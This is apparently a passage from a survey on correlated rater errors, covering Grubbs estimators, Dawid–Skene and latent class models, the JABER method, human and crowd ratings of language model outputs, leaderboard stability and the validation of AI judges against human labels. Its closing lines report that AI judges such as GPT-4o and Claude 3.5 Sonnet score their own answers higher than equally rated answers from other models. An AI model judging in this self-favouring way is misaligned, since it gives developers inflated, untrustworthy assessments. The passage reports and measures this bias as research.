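This is the idea behind the estimators that Grubbs published in 1948 for comparing measuring instruments. To estimate one instrument's error variance, his version for two instruments subtracts the covariance between their readings from the variance of that instrument's readings. Lombard and Potgieter (2012), in *Another look at the Grubbs estimators*, note that this often needs very large samples. The method also assumes that errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, which isn't so for raters A and B in the five-answer table. The formula gives an error variance of 2 − 2.6 = −0.6 for A, which is impossible, and 5.2 − 2.6 = 2.6 for B. The real error variances are 5.2 for A and 3.2 for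 B, so the formula also ranks the less accurate rater as the more accurate one.

Correlated errors also spoil the version for three raters. Each variance of a difference is then too small by twice the covariance between the two errors, and the formula gives

var(e₁) − cov(e₁, e₂) − cov(e₁, e₃) + cov(e₂, e₃)

With error variances of 1 and correlations of 0.5, that comes to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the estimate misses half of each rater's error variance. If the missing half is an error that all the raters share on each item, more data cannot recover it, because it cancels out of every difference between raters, just as the true score does.

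The result is less fair when only some raters share errors. Suppose all three error variances are 1, raters 1 and 2 have an error correlation of 0.5, and rater 3's errors are independent of both. The formula then gives estimated error variances of 0.5 for raters 1 and 2 and 1.5 for rater 3, so rater 3 looks three times as noisy as the others even though all three are equally good.

### The Dawid–Skene model

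The classic method for labels comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates individual error rates in patient records when the true responses are unavailable.

Their model gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater uses each label for each kind of item. With two labels, it comes down to two error rates: how often the rater rejects acceptable answers and how often the rater accepts unacceptable ones. Nobody knows these rates or the true labels, but either would make it easy to estimate the other. The procedure therefore starts with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

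1. Treat the current label probabilities as correct, and calculate each rater's confusion matrix and how common each true label is.
2. Treat those figures as correct, and recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item.

The method repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. This is an example of the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call a "slow but sure" way to find the estimates that make the observed labels most probable.

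The benefit is that a good rater can overrule several poor ones. Suppose that half of all answers are acceptable, and that one rater is right 95% of the time and two others only 60% of the time. If the good rater accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that it is acceptable are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.60)² ≈ 8.4

or about 89%, although the majority vote would reject it.

That multiplication assumes conditional independence, which means that once an answer's true label is known, one rater's label gives no further information about another's. The calculation therefore treats two rejections as two separate pieces of evidence. If the second rater always repeats the first rater's mistakes, it counts one piece of evidence twice.

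### How a bloc takes over

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, half are acceptable, and 200 of the 500 unacceptable ones are long and fluent. Three raters accept all 200 of these and judge every other answer correctly, so each is 80% accurate. Two careful raters are each right 90% of the time on every kind of answer, and their errors are independent.

The bloc of three wins every majority vote, so the procedure starts by treating the bloc's labels as the truth. The first step estimates each bloc member's accuracy at 100%. It estimates the careful raters' accuracy at 74%, because rejecting a long, bad answer counts as a mistake. In the second step, the raters with an estimated accuracy of 100% overrule everyone else, so the labels don't change and the procedure stops.

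Even starting the procedure from the true labels wouldn't help. When a long, bad answer is rejected by both careful raters, the procedure initially estimates only a 16% chance that it is acceptable. But the model treats the bloc's three votes as independent, so it fits the data better when it estimates that those raters are more accurate. Over the next three rounds, the probability rises to 49%, 90% and more than 99%.

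The outcome depends on how many raters are careful. With four careful raters instead of two, a long, bad answer that all four reject stays rejected. But a project doesn't know in advance which raters are careful.

### Counting what the labels can settle

Comparing the number of parameters with the number of proportions that can vary shows the limits of these methods. Three raters who each choose between two labels can produce eight patterns. The proportions of these patterns must add up to 1, so seven are free to vary. The independent model has one parameter for how common acceptable answers are and two error rates for each rater. *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) gives the total for J raters as 1 + 2J, or seven for three raters.

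| Raters | Free proportions | Parameters if errors are independent | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

Two raters don't provide enough information to estimate their error rates without further assumptions. Spencer describes how the statisticians Gastwirth and Sinclair got around this in a study of 411 American trials from the 1950s, each with a verdict from both the jury and the judge. They assumed that judges and juries had the same error rates in burglary trials as in car-theft trials, while the share of guilty defendants differed. That gave them six free proportions from which to estimate six parameters. They estimated that judges convicted 0% of innocent defendants, but the standard error was about 40 percentage points, so the estimate is almost uninformative. They also assumed that the judge's and jury's errors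 were independent, although both had heard the same evidence. Spencer questions whether their model was right, because cases vary in difficulty and in the strength of the evidence.

With three raters, the model that assumes independent errors needs all seven proportions to estimate its parameters. None are left to test that assumption, so a good fit is no evidence for it. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived explicit formulas for the estimates with three medical tests. They found that the formulas are reasonable under conditional independence but have "no basis when it fails".

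With four or more raters, we can test whether their errors are independent, but passing the test proves little. Suppose that raters are right with probability 0.875 on 90% of answers and with probability 0.125 on the other 10%, which are misleading. Their average accuracy is 80%. A model that assumes independent errors will fit their labels perfectly and estimate their accuracy at 87.5%, whether there are four raters or four hundred. It treats each misleading answer as if its true label were the opposite one, so the raters seem to be right about those answers 87.5% of the time too. If 30% of answers were misleading, the real accuracy would be 65%, and the labels could look exactly the same.

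The hidden category in such a model, called the latent class, is whatever category makes the raters' labels independent, which may not be the true one. Uebersax showed in 1988 that the model's error rates can't exceed the real ones if two conditions hold, and Spencer builds on this result. The first condition is that each rater's two error rates in the model add up to no more than 1, which is true if the rater does no worse than guessing. The second is that once the latent class is known, the true class adds no information about the labels.

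Spencer gives two examples in which researchers could check the results against a more reliable source. In one, 666 people took three hearing tests and a more definitive assessment. In the other, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had received a poor or failing grade, and the researchers looked up the official records. The three questions correspond to three raters.

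| Test or question | False positives, checked | False positives, model | Missed cases, checked | Missed cases, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 40.1% | 12.9% | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Hearing test 2 | 36.0% | 13.3% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Hearing test 3 | 53.7% | 31.2% | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| Grade question 1 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| Grade question 2 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| Grade question 3 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 25.0% | 1.2% |

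The model's figure is too low in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and the exception is small enough to be chance. The most striking gaps are in the missed cases for grade questions 1 and 3, where a quarter of the graduates with a poor grade didn't report it, but the model's estimate is 1% or 2%. This is probably because graduates who had forgotten a bad grade or wanted to hide it didn't report it on any of the questions, and their consistency made their answers look truthful.

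### Models that allow dependence

The leftover proportions can sometimes show that independence has failed. In the bloc example, the three biased raters accept 700 answers, of which each careful rater rejects 230. If the bloc were right and the careful raters' errors were independent, the two careful raters should have about 76 rejections in common among the 700, but they have 167.

So some raters share errors, but the patterns don't show which ones. The bloc may be wrong about the long answers, in which case it is 80% accurate and the careful raters are 90% accurate. Or the bloc may always be right and the two careful raters may share a habit of rejecting good long answers, in which case the careful raters are 74% accurate. Both explanations reproduce all 32 patterns exactly.

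Statisticians have proposed several kinds of dependence model. Spencer describes one by Vacek (1985), which lets each pair of tests have correlated errors within a class. With four raters there are six pairs and two classes, so allowing every correlation adds 12 parameters to the original nine, and all 21 must be estimated from only 15 free proportions. When Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) added dependence terms in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, their data also held too little information for a unique estimate, so they developed an iterative algorithm that limits the number of parameters.

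Using fewer terms means deciding which pairs to include. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, this choice should ideally be based on how the tests work. For raters, that might mean knowing who trained together. The dependence may also be limited to one kind of item, as it is for the bloc, whose members make mistakes only on unacceptable answers. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers don't always know whether dependence exists in every class or only in some.

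In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) avoided choosing which dependence terms to include by evaluating shrinkage priors, which pull each term towards zero unless the data support it. The outside information here is the expectation that most of these terms are small. That seems reasonable if a few raters share errors, but less so if the whole panel likes long answers.

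Qu, Tan and Kutner (1996) took another approach, giving each item a hidden value that makes every rater more or less likely to choose a particular label, much like the shared item error s. This model, which Spencer also describes, needs far fewer parameters than a separate correlation for each pair of raters. But it assumes that the hidden values follow a bell curve and are unrelated to the item's class. Other researchers have assumed instead that items fall into a few distinct types.

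*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows with theory, simulations and real data that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimated accuracy of the tests and the estimated frequency of the disease. When there are only a few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which one is wrong. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of methods for studying the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, the forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Few rating projects have more than ten people label every item.

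In a follow-up paper, Albert and Dodd assumed that a definitive test was available for some cases. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, having the test for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. In the example with the bloc, a few long answers with known labels would be enough to show which explanation was right. A project needs gold items for this, but far fewer than it would need to check every item.

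### Two panels with different errors

For numerical scores, factor models play the same role as latent-class models. They explain the covariances between raters' scores by a few unseen variables, or factors. Like the measures of agreement, a factor model can't separate true scores from an error that affects every rater equally. It will fit one factor that combines both, which an analyst may mistake for quality alone.

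The model isn't identified, which means that different parameter values produce exactly the same data, so even an infinite amount of data wouldn't show which values are right. *Structural equation models for regression with measurement error* (Brunner, 2007) gives an example that could describe one rater's scores and an outcome that depends on the true scores. The rater's scores have a variance of 5, the outcome has a variance of 25, and their covariance is 8. The true scores could have a variance of 4 and the rater's errors a variance of 1, in which case the outcome rises by 2 for every point of true score. Or the variances could be 8/3 and 7/3, and the outcome could rise by 3. (Brunner's text has 2 in both cases, but the second case needs 3 to give the right covariance.)

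Brunner proposes measuring everything twice, preferably on different occasions and with different procedures. Errors may be correlated within a procedure but must be independent between procedures. The covariance between the two sets of measurements then equals the variance of the true scores.

Suppose the true scores of a set of answers have a variance of 1, and the errors that a panel's raters share on each answer have a variance of 0.5. The scores of two raters from this panel then have a covariance of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A second panel scores the same answers on the same scale but checks each claim against references, and its errors are unrelated to the first panel's, so the covariance between raters from different panels is 1. Subtracting this from 1.5 gives 0.5, the variance of the first panel's shared errors.

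This estimate depends on the assumption that the panels' errors are unrelated. If the second panel also likes long answers, but half as much, the covariance between panels rises to 1.25 and the estimated shared error falls to 0.25. An analyst could not detect the mistake from these covariances. The assumption is more believable if the second panel uses a different procedure, not just different people, because two panels that read the same answers with the same instructions could easily overrate the same ones. Brunner also warns that wrongly treating correlated errors as independent can do as much damage as ignoring measurement error.

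### Crowdsourcing models with correlated workers

Crowdsourcing projects often have hundreds of workers who each label only a few items, so estimating a correlation for every pair of workers is impractical. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) proposes the enhanced Bayesian classifier combination (EBCC) model, which can handle missing labels and large groups of workers.

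EBCC divides each true class into several subtypes, as *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) explains. For example, unacceptable answers might be divided into short ones, which workers usually reject, and long ones, which they usually accept. Workers' errors are then correlated across the whole class because workers tend to fail on the same subtype.

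Li and colleagues compared EBCC with ten benchmark methods on 17 real datasets, and EBCC had the highest mean accuracy. This is good evidence that modelling correlation can improve labels in practice, but an average over 17 datasets doesn't show what happens when most workers are wrong about a subtype.

In the example with the bloc, a model with subtypes could separate the long, bad answers into their own group, which three raters accept and two usually reject. But the labels would be the same whether the group was acceptable or unacceptable, so classifying it requires an assumption or more data. Assuming that most raters are usually right would favour the bloc. Using a few gold items from the group would be safer.

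### JABER: leaving the question open

*JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking labels one at a time. It starts with an existing label and, rather than relying on agreement alone, tracks the probability of each combination of two facts: whether the label is correct, and whether a shared bias is affecting the judges. After each new judgment, it chooses whether to accept the label, ask another judge to inspect it, get a replacement label, send the item to a more reliable arbitrator, or leave it unresolved. The choice depends on the cost of each step and the penalty for a wrong label.

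The probability that an inspection supports the current label is σ(w + d) if the label is correct and σ(−w + d) if it is wrong, where

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and e is the usual mathematical constant, not an error. The strength of the inspection is w, and the push from the bias is d, which is zero when no bias is active. If w is 1, a correct label with no bias gets support 73% of the time. So does a wrong label with a bias of d = 2 in its favour, because −1 + 2 is also 1. Yang and colleagues call this aliasing: the two explanations predict exactly the same judgments, so further inspections can't tell them apart.

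Suppose that the label starts with a 60% chance of being correct, there is a 25% chance that the bias is active, and the label is in fact wrong but has the bias in its favour. As inspections accumulate, the probability that JABER assigns to the label being correct approaches

(0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) ≈ 0.82

A method that treats the inspections as independent will end up assigning near-total confidence to the wrong label. JABER's confidence stays at 82%, which is still misleadingly high but low enough that another kind of check can be tried. A replacement label or an arbitrator can help if the bias is smaller, relative to the strength of that check, than it is for inspections.

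JABER needs a lot of outside information to do this: the strength of each kind of check, the likely size and frequency of the bias, and a visible cue, such as length, for which label the bias would favour. In the main simulations, Yang and colleagues generated the judgments from JABER's own model and gave it the correct values. They compared JABER with a version that tracks the same two probabilities but ignores the connection between them. When a wrong label added 80 times as much to the loss as an inspection, JABER's expected loss was 4.65% lower on average over 25 combinations of bias strengths, with reductions from 0.6% to 13.2%. Looking several steps ahead instead of one reduced the loss by 10.05% in a separate simulation.

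A method can have a lower expected loss and still make more mistakes. In one setting, labels were 70% likely to be correct and an error counted only 20 times as much as an inspection. JABER accepted a wrong label 30% of the time, compared with about 18.5% for the method that assumed independence. JABER's expected loss was 6.00, exactly 30% of 20, which is the same as accepting every label unchecked. The other method's loss was 6.31 because its inspections added more loss than they prevented.

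Yang and colleagues also tested JABER on claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with known answers. All the judges were language models, so the test doesn't show how well JABER works with human raters. They estimated JABER's settings from 16 claims, then tested it on 40 others, giving 32 of them correct labels and eight wrong ones. To create a shared bias, they gave the same background account, which could be misleading, to the models that inspected and replaced labels. The arbitrator wasn't given the account and searched for evidence on its own.

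| Method | Wrong final labels out of 40 | Average loss (thousandths of a yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| JABER | 0 | 0.88 |
| Same probabilities, connection ignored | 0 | 0.91 |
| Looking one step ahead | 0 | 1.07 |
| Assuming independent judgments | 1 | 2.05 |
| Always using the arbitrator | 0 | 2.64 |

JABER made no errors, but neither did seven of the 14 alternatives. Its main advantage was that it cost about a third as much as sending every claim to the arbitrator. The gap between JABER and the method that assumed independence came from a single wrong label, and the 95% interval for the difference in loss included zero. A fixed order of checks, chosen in advance with JABER's model, gave the same results as JABER on all 40 claims.

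The results also depended on the penalties, which the researchers had chosen partly because JABER did well with them on the first 16 claims. With a smaller penalty for errors and a relatively larger one for unresolved claims, JABER's loss was 19% higher than the loss of the version that ignored the connection.

Another of their tests suggests that aliasing occurs in practice, at least for automated judges. They used answer pairs from LLMBar, a dataset with known human preferences, including a set designed to mislead. On that set, further judgments by other models supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong. Only 18 of the initial choices were wrong, so the second figure is imprecise, but they found no sign that asking more of these judges would have exposed the mistakes.

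## Human ratings of model outputs

Developers usually collect ratings to find out which of two systems gives better answers. Subtracting one system's score from the other's removes some of the raters' errors, so in this respect a comparison is more reliable than a single score.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose the same rater scores the answers of systems A and B to one prompt. In the four-part model of scoring errors, the difference between the two scores is

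x_A − x_B = (1 + g)(θ_A − θ_B) + (s_A − s_B) + (u_A − u_B)

The rater's offset cancels because the same person rates both systems. If one group of people rates A and another rates B, any difference between the groups' average offsets becomes part of the measured gap. The slope error g stretches or shrinks the gap but doesn't normally change which system is ahead.

Errors that raters share about an item cancel in a comparison of two answers only if they affect both answers equally. If answers A and B both repeat a popular myth that the raters believe, both scores are too high, but the gap between them can still be right. If only A repeats it, A's score is too high relative to B's.

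When raters share a bias toward some style, it affects a comparison between two systems only if the systems differ in that style. Suppose raters give 0.1 undeserved points for every extra 50 words. This doesn't affect the comparison if both systems write equally long answers, but if system A's answers average 150 words longer, A gains 0.3 points.

Suppose A and B are equally good, and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the average difference is 1/√1000, or 0.032, so the false gap of 0.3 points is about 9.5 standard errors from zero. The gap would be 3 standard errors from zero with 100 prompts and 30 with 10,000. Adding prompts or raters therefore makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

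A significance test can't detect this mistake. It only checks whether the gap could be due to chance in which prompts the developer chose, and raters would score A higher on other prompts too.

In some physical measurements, scientists know enough about their instruments to prove that two errors cancel. In his part of the encyclopedia article he shared with Elashoff, Mosteller mentions the hope that survey biases will also cancel when researchers compare two groups. But he adds the statistician Joseph Berkson's warning that no general theorem states "Given any two wrong numbers, their difference is right."

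### Confident answers and missed errors

Systems also differ in ways that are harder to measure than word count, such as how confident they sound. Hosking and colleagues studied this in 2023. In their first experiment, crowdworkers checked 900 texts, written by four language models and by people, for ten types of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

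The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while getting facts wrong or misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. A system that rarely refuses could therefore get a higher overall score than a more accurate one. The estimate covers only errors that the crowdworkers noticed.

The second experiment tested how many errors crowdworkers missed. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound unsure or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 answers. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The following results are for confidence and exclude refusals.

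| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Request misrepresented, crowd | Request misrepresented, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the answers became more assertive, the crowd raters found fewer factual errors and the researchers found more. Ranking the three styles for accuracy by the crowd's figures would therefore put them in reverse order.

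If the researchers spread their 300 checks evenly over the five versions, each percentage comes from about 60 answers or fewer, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be chance. There is better evidence that the gap between crowd and researchers grew, from 5.4 to 22.3 points, an increase of a little over two standard errors by a rough calculation. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their checks weren't strictly unbiased. The instruction affected length as well as tone, since the unsure answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong.

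Agreement between the crowdworkers did little to reveal the problem, because people who overlook the same error also agree that the answer contains none. In the first experiment, Hosking and colleagues described the crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors as good, at 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, another measure that adjusts for chance.

Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. That could mean raters reward confidence, or that good answers come across as confident.

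Training the raters may help, as Hosking and colleagues suggested. For *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used an in-house team trained on their guidelines and removed anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks. On 210 answers that a more experienced team had also rated, the trained raters' accuracy averaged 91% and was above 84% for each of six qualities, one of which covered factual correctness.

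Raters could have missed many errors and still produced those figures. If only 10% of answers contain an error, a rater who never notices one is right 90% of the time. The 2023 crowdworkers could have matched the researchers on up to 84% of the answers written without special instructions, even though they reported only about a fifth as many factual errors. Spiliopoulou and colleagues didn't vary how confident the answers sounded, so they couldn't test whether training protects raters against a confident tone.

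### Few raters and many items

The false gap of 9.5 standard errors came from an error that all the raters shared. A developer can also be too sure of a result when a few people supplied most of the ratings, even if their biases differ.

Survey statisticians faced this problem with interviewers. An interviewer who misunderstands a question may push the answers of every household on their list in the same direction. Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and Max Bershad of the US Census Bureau dealt with such errors in a 1961 paper on measurement errors in censuses and surveys. A later report from the Bureau that cites their work, Biemer and Stokes (1984), in *An Improved Procedure for Estimating the Components of Response Variance*, uses a model that comes down to

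recorded answer = true answer + b + e

where b is a systematic error common to everyone a particular interviewer questions, and e covers all the other errors. For ratings, b is a rater's offset, and the model treats the raters as a random sample from a larger population.

If k raters each score m different items, the errors give the overall average a variance of

σ_b²/k + σ_e²/(km)

More items per rater shrink only the second term. If λ is the share of the error variance that comes from b, the km ratings are worth as much as

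km / [1 + (m − 1)λ]

ratings with independent errors. This has the same form as the effective number of raters, but λ describes one rater's errors on different items, not different raters' errors on the same item.

If ten people each rate 100 answers, and only 5% of the error variance comes from b, the error shared by all of one person's ratings, their 1,000 ratings are worth 1,000/5.95, or about 168, independent ones. If each person rates 1,000 answers instead, the 10,000 ratings are worth about 196. The figure stays below 200 however many answers these ten people rate.

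Biemer and Stokes explain that correlated errors make the usual estimates of variance too small, so results look more reliable than they are. Their remedy is to estimate the size of b, which requires dividing the cases in some areas randomly between interviewers. Otherwise, it is hard to tell whether unusual results come from a harsh interviewer or an unusual neighbourhood. Projects that give each rater a separate batch of answers have the same problem, since low scores could mean a harsh rater or a weak batch.

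If every rater scores both systems, b cancels from the comparison. But a rater may also favor one system. For example, someone who dislikes long answers will mark down the wordier system across prompts, and only adding more raters can average out that preference.

### Eight systems and three raters

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) reports an example of correlated rater errors in its own benchmark. Eight language models expressed the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored every model's emojis for the same 290 Bangla sentences from 1 to 5, which gave 6,960 ratings with none missing.

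The three correlations between pairs of raters were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.039, so agreement was about what chance would produce. Alpha was lower than the correlations partly because the raters' average scores were very different, at 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35.

Whether the models appeared to differ depended on which source of variation they were compared against. Statisticians make this comparison by dividing one "mean square" by another, and a ratio well above 1 suggests a real difference.

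| Comparison | Ratio of mean squares | p-value | Pairs of models that differ significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models against leftover noise | 11.85 / 0.64 ≈ 18.6 | below 10⁻¹⁶ | 19 of 28 |
| Models against raters' disagreement about models | 11.85 / 20.25 ≈ 0.59 | 0.76 | 0 of 28 |

(The counts of pairs come from separate tests that treated either the sentences or the raters as the sample.)

The first comparison, which is the usual one, addresses whether these three people would prefer the same models on other sentences. The second addresses whether other people would prefer them too, which is normally the purpose of a leaderboard. All three raters' scores favored the same model in only five of the 28 pairs.

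With three raters, the second test is weak, so its result doesn't mean that the eight models were equally good. Based on the mean squares, a gap between two models would have to reach about 0.46 points to be significant, and the largest gap in the study was 0.34. Under the first test, about 0.08 points would have been enough.

Removing one rater changed the winner in two of three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first to last. (The paper's abstract says that removing any rater changes the winner, but its own table shows that Gemma-3-27B stayed first in one case.)

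Sadab and Sakhawat calculated how many raters a panel would need for reliable average scores. They estimated the existing study's reliability at 0.336, where 1 is perfect, and estimated that reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters. With only three raters, reliability would not reach 0.8 however many sentences they rated.

Even 27 may be optimistic. The eight models' average scores have a variance of 0.0136. If the models were equally good and the raters just had different favourites, averaging three raters would still produce a variance of about

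(20.25 − 0.64) / (290 × 3) ≈ 0.0225

So the averages differ by less than expected from the raters' tastes alone. The standard estimate of the real differences between models is therefore zero, and it can't be used to calculate how many raters would be needed to detect them. The figure of 27 appears to have been calculated as if the observed differences were real.

The average number of emojis a model used accounted for 78.7% of the variance between the models' average scores, and each additional emoji was associated with a score 0.159 points higher. Gemma-3-27B, in first place, averaged 4.95 emojis, and Grok-4-Fast, in last place, averaged 2.58. At that rate, the difference of 2.37 emojis would predict a gap of 0.38 points between the two models, more than the actual gap of 0.34.

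To control for length, Sadab and Sakhawat also compared pairs of models only on sentences for which both had used the same number of emojis. In these 2,599 comparisons, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first, and the new ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.12 with the original.

A longer string of emojis might capture an emotion better, so the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a sentence's emotion label from the emojis alone. The classifier scored highest on emojis from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-4-Fast, the models that used the fewest. Their scores were 0.657 and 0.655 out of 1, narrowly ahead of Gemma-3-27B at 0.653. The extra emojis therefore seem to have added little information about the labelled emotion. That makes the preference for length look like an error, although the labels are crude and can't show whether the emojis matched a sentence's tone.

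The size of the error varied among the three raters. One gave 0.329 more points per extra emoji, another gave 0.085 more, and the third gave slightly fewer points to longer emoji strings, though this effect was not significant. The first rater's habit alone adds about 0.11 points per emoji to the three-person average, or 0.26 points over the 2.37-emoji difference between Gemma and Grok.

The study therefore supports the earlier finding that surface features sway ratings, but it changes the explanation of how they do so. Hosking and colleagues reported results for the crowd as a whole, whereas in this study most of the distortion came from one rater. A larger panel would have diluted that rater's effect if few other people had the same habit. But the study had only three people rating emojis in one language, so it can't show how common the habit is, let alone how common it would be among people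 rating paragraphs.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Raters from the same source may share standards and mistakes, even in a larger panel. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the effect of drawing raters from a different source. Its main data come from MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 preference pairs from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair.

The experts disagreed with each other on the labels for 50.1% of pairs. When two people disagree, their majority label depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. Even on those pairs, the crowdworkers and experts gave different labels 23.6% of the time and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. In most of the other disagreements, one group saw a tie and the other saw a winner.

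Yet the two groups' labels ranked the six models identically. A ranking depends on each model's overall win rate, where reversals in opposite directions mostly cancel. If 92 of a model's 1,000 comparisons change winner, 50 in its favour and 42 against, its win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points.

In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two neighbouring models swap ranks only if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between their win rates. Jha estimated how often this would happen on larger leaderboards by spreading more models evenly over the same range of win rates.

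| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

These probabilities are rough. Jha trusts them partly because resampling the real data also gave 28% for six models. But the real models aren't evenly spaced. Two of them are only 0.8 points apart, and Jha's method gives that pair a 38% chance of swapping. The full ranking is at least as likely to change as the order of any one pair, so the two methods agree less than they appear to. The trend is more trustworthy than the exact values, since more models in the same range leave smaller gaps between them. Swapping two models that are 0.4 points apart does little harm unless someone relies on their order.

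It is harder to say what the disagreement on individual pairs means. Part of it may be chance. Imagine that crowdworkers and experts are equally skilled, and that each person independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. If two people from each group judge every pair and we keep only the pairs on which each group agrees internally, the groups will choose opposite winners on

2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² ≈ 11%

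of them. So a reversal rate of 9.2% doesn't by itself show any difference between the groups. A useful check would be to compare two crowdworkers with two other crowdworkers, but MultiPref has only two for each pair.

The shifts in win rates are better evidence. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone should shift its win rate by roughly one percentage point. The standard deviation of 1.9 suggests there is also a small, real difference between the groups.

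That difference could be an error shared by most of one group. The crowdworkers may have overlooked factual mistakes in fluent answers, as the crowd did in 2023, while the experts noticed them. Or the groups may have had different standards, with experts preferring a precise answer and crowdworkers preferring one they could follow. Either explanation would produce the same labels. Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, either. Jha also looked at MT-Bench, another set of comparisons, rated by the benchmark's authors and by recruited experts. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

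One way to separate the two explanations is to ask both groups a narrower question about the pairs where they chose opposite winners, such as which answer contains more false statements, and check the claims against references. If the experts were right much more often, the crowdworkers probably made a shared error. If both groups answered the factual question equally well but still preferred different answers, they would differ in what they valued. The developer would then need to decide whose preferences the system is meant to serve, because hiring more people from either group wouldn't settle that.

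### Checking an AI judge against human labels

Developers increasingly use a language model instead of people to score answers. They usually test such an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. If the judge shares the raters' mistakes, this test makes it look more accurate than it is.

Suppose true scores have a variance of 1, and a panel of people shares item errors with a variance of 0.5. The panel is large enough that its private noise averages out. Two AI judges each have private noise with a variance of 0.5. One judge also shares all of the panel's item errors, and the other shares none.

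| AI judge | Correlation with the human panel | Correlation with true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shares the panel's errors | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Doesn't share them | 0.67 | 0.82 |

A developer who picks the judge that agrees better with people will pick the less accurate one.

Jha measured how much a judge's apparent accuracy depends on who supplied the labels. Three AI judges compared each pair of answers from MultiPref in both orders. The results cover only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict both times.

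| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points (0.8 to 6.7) |

All three judges looked better when the crowdworkers supplied the labels, but the effect isn't very secure. In the analysis Jha had chosen in advance, which used all the pairs, the differences were only 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three intervals touched zero. The judges were also inconsistent when the answers changed places. The first reversed its choice on 44.6% of pairs, and the other two did so on about 24%.

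The result is consistent with judges sharing crowdworkers' biases, but it shows only that the judges are closer to crowdworkers than to experts. That would count as a shared error only if the experts were right where the two groups differed. Jha suggests that developers may have trained the judges on crowdworkers' preferences, but couldn't test this without information about the training data.

Human labels also serve as the standard when researchers look for a judge's own biases. Spiliopoulou and colleagues wanted to know whether AI judges favor their own answers. They collected answers to 596 prompts from nine models, had the same models score them, and used the average score of three trained people as the measure of quality. Leaving out some terms, their model is

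judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer)

A positive γ means the judge scores its own answers higher than other answers that people rated equally good. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both had a positive γ.

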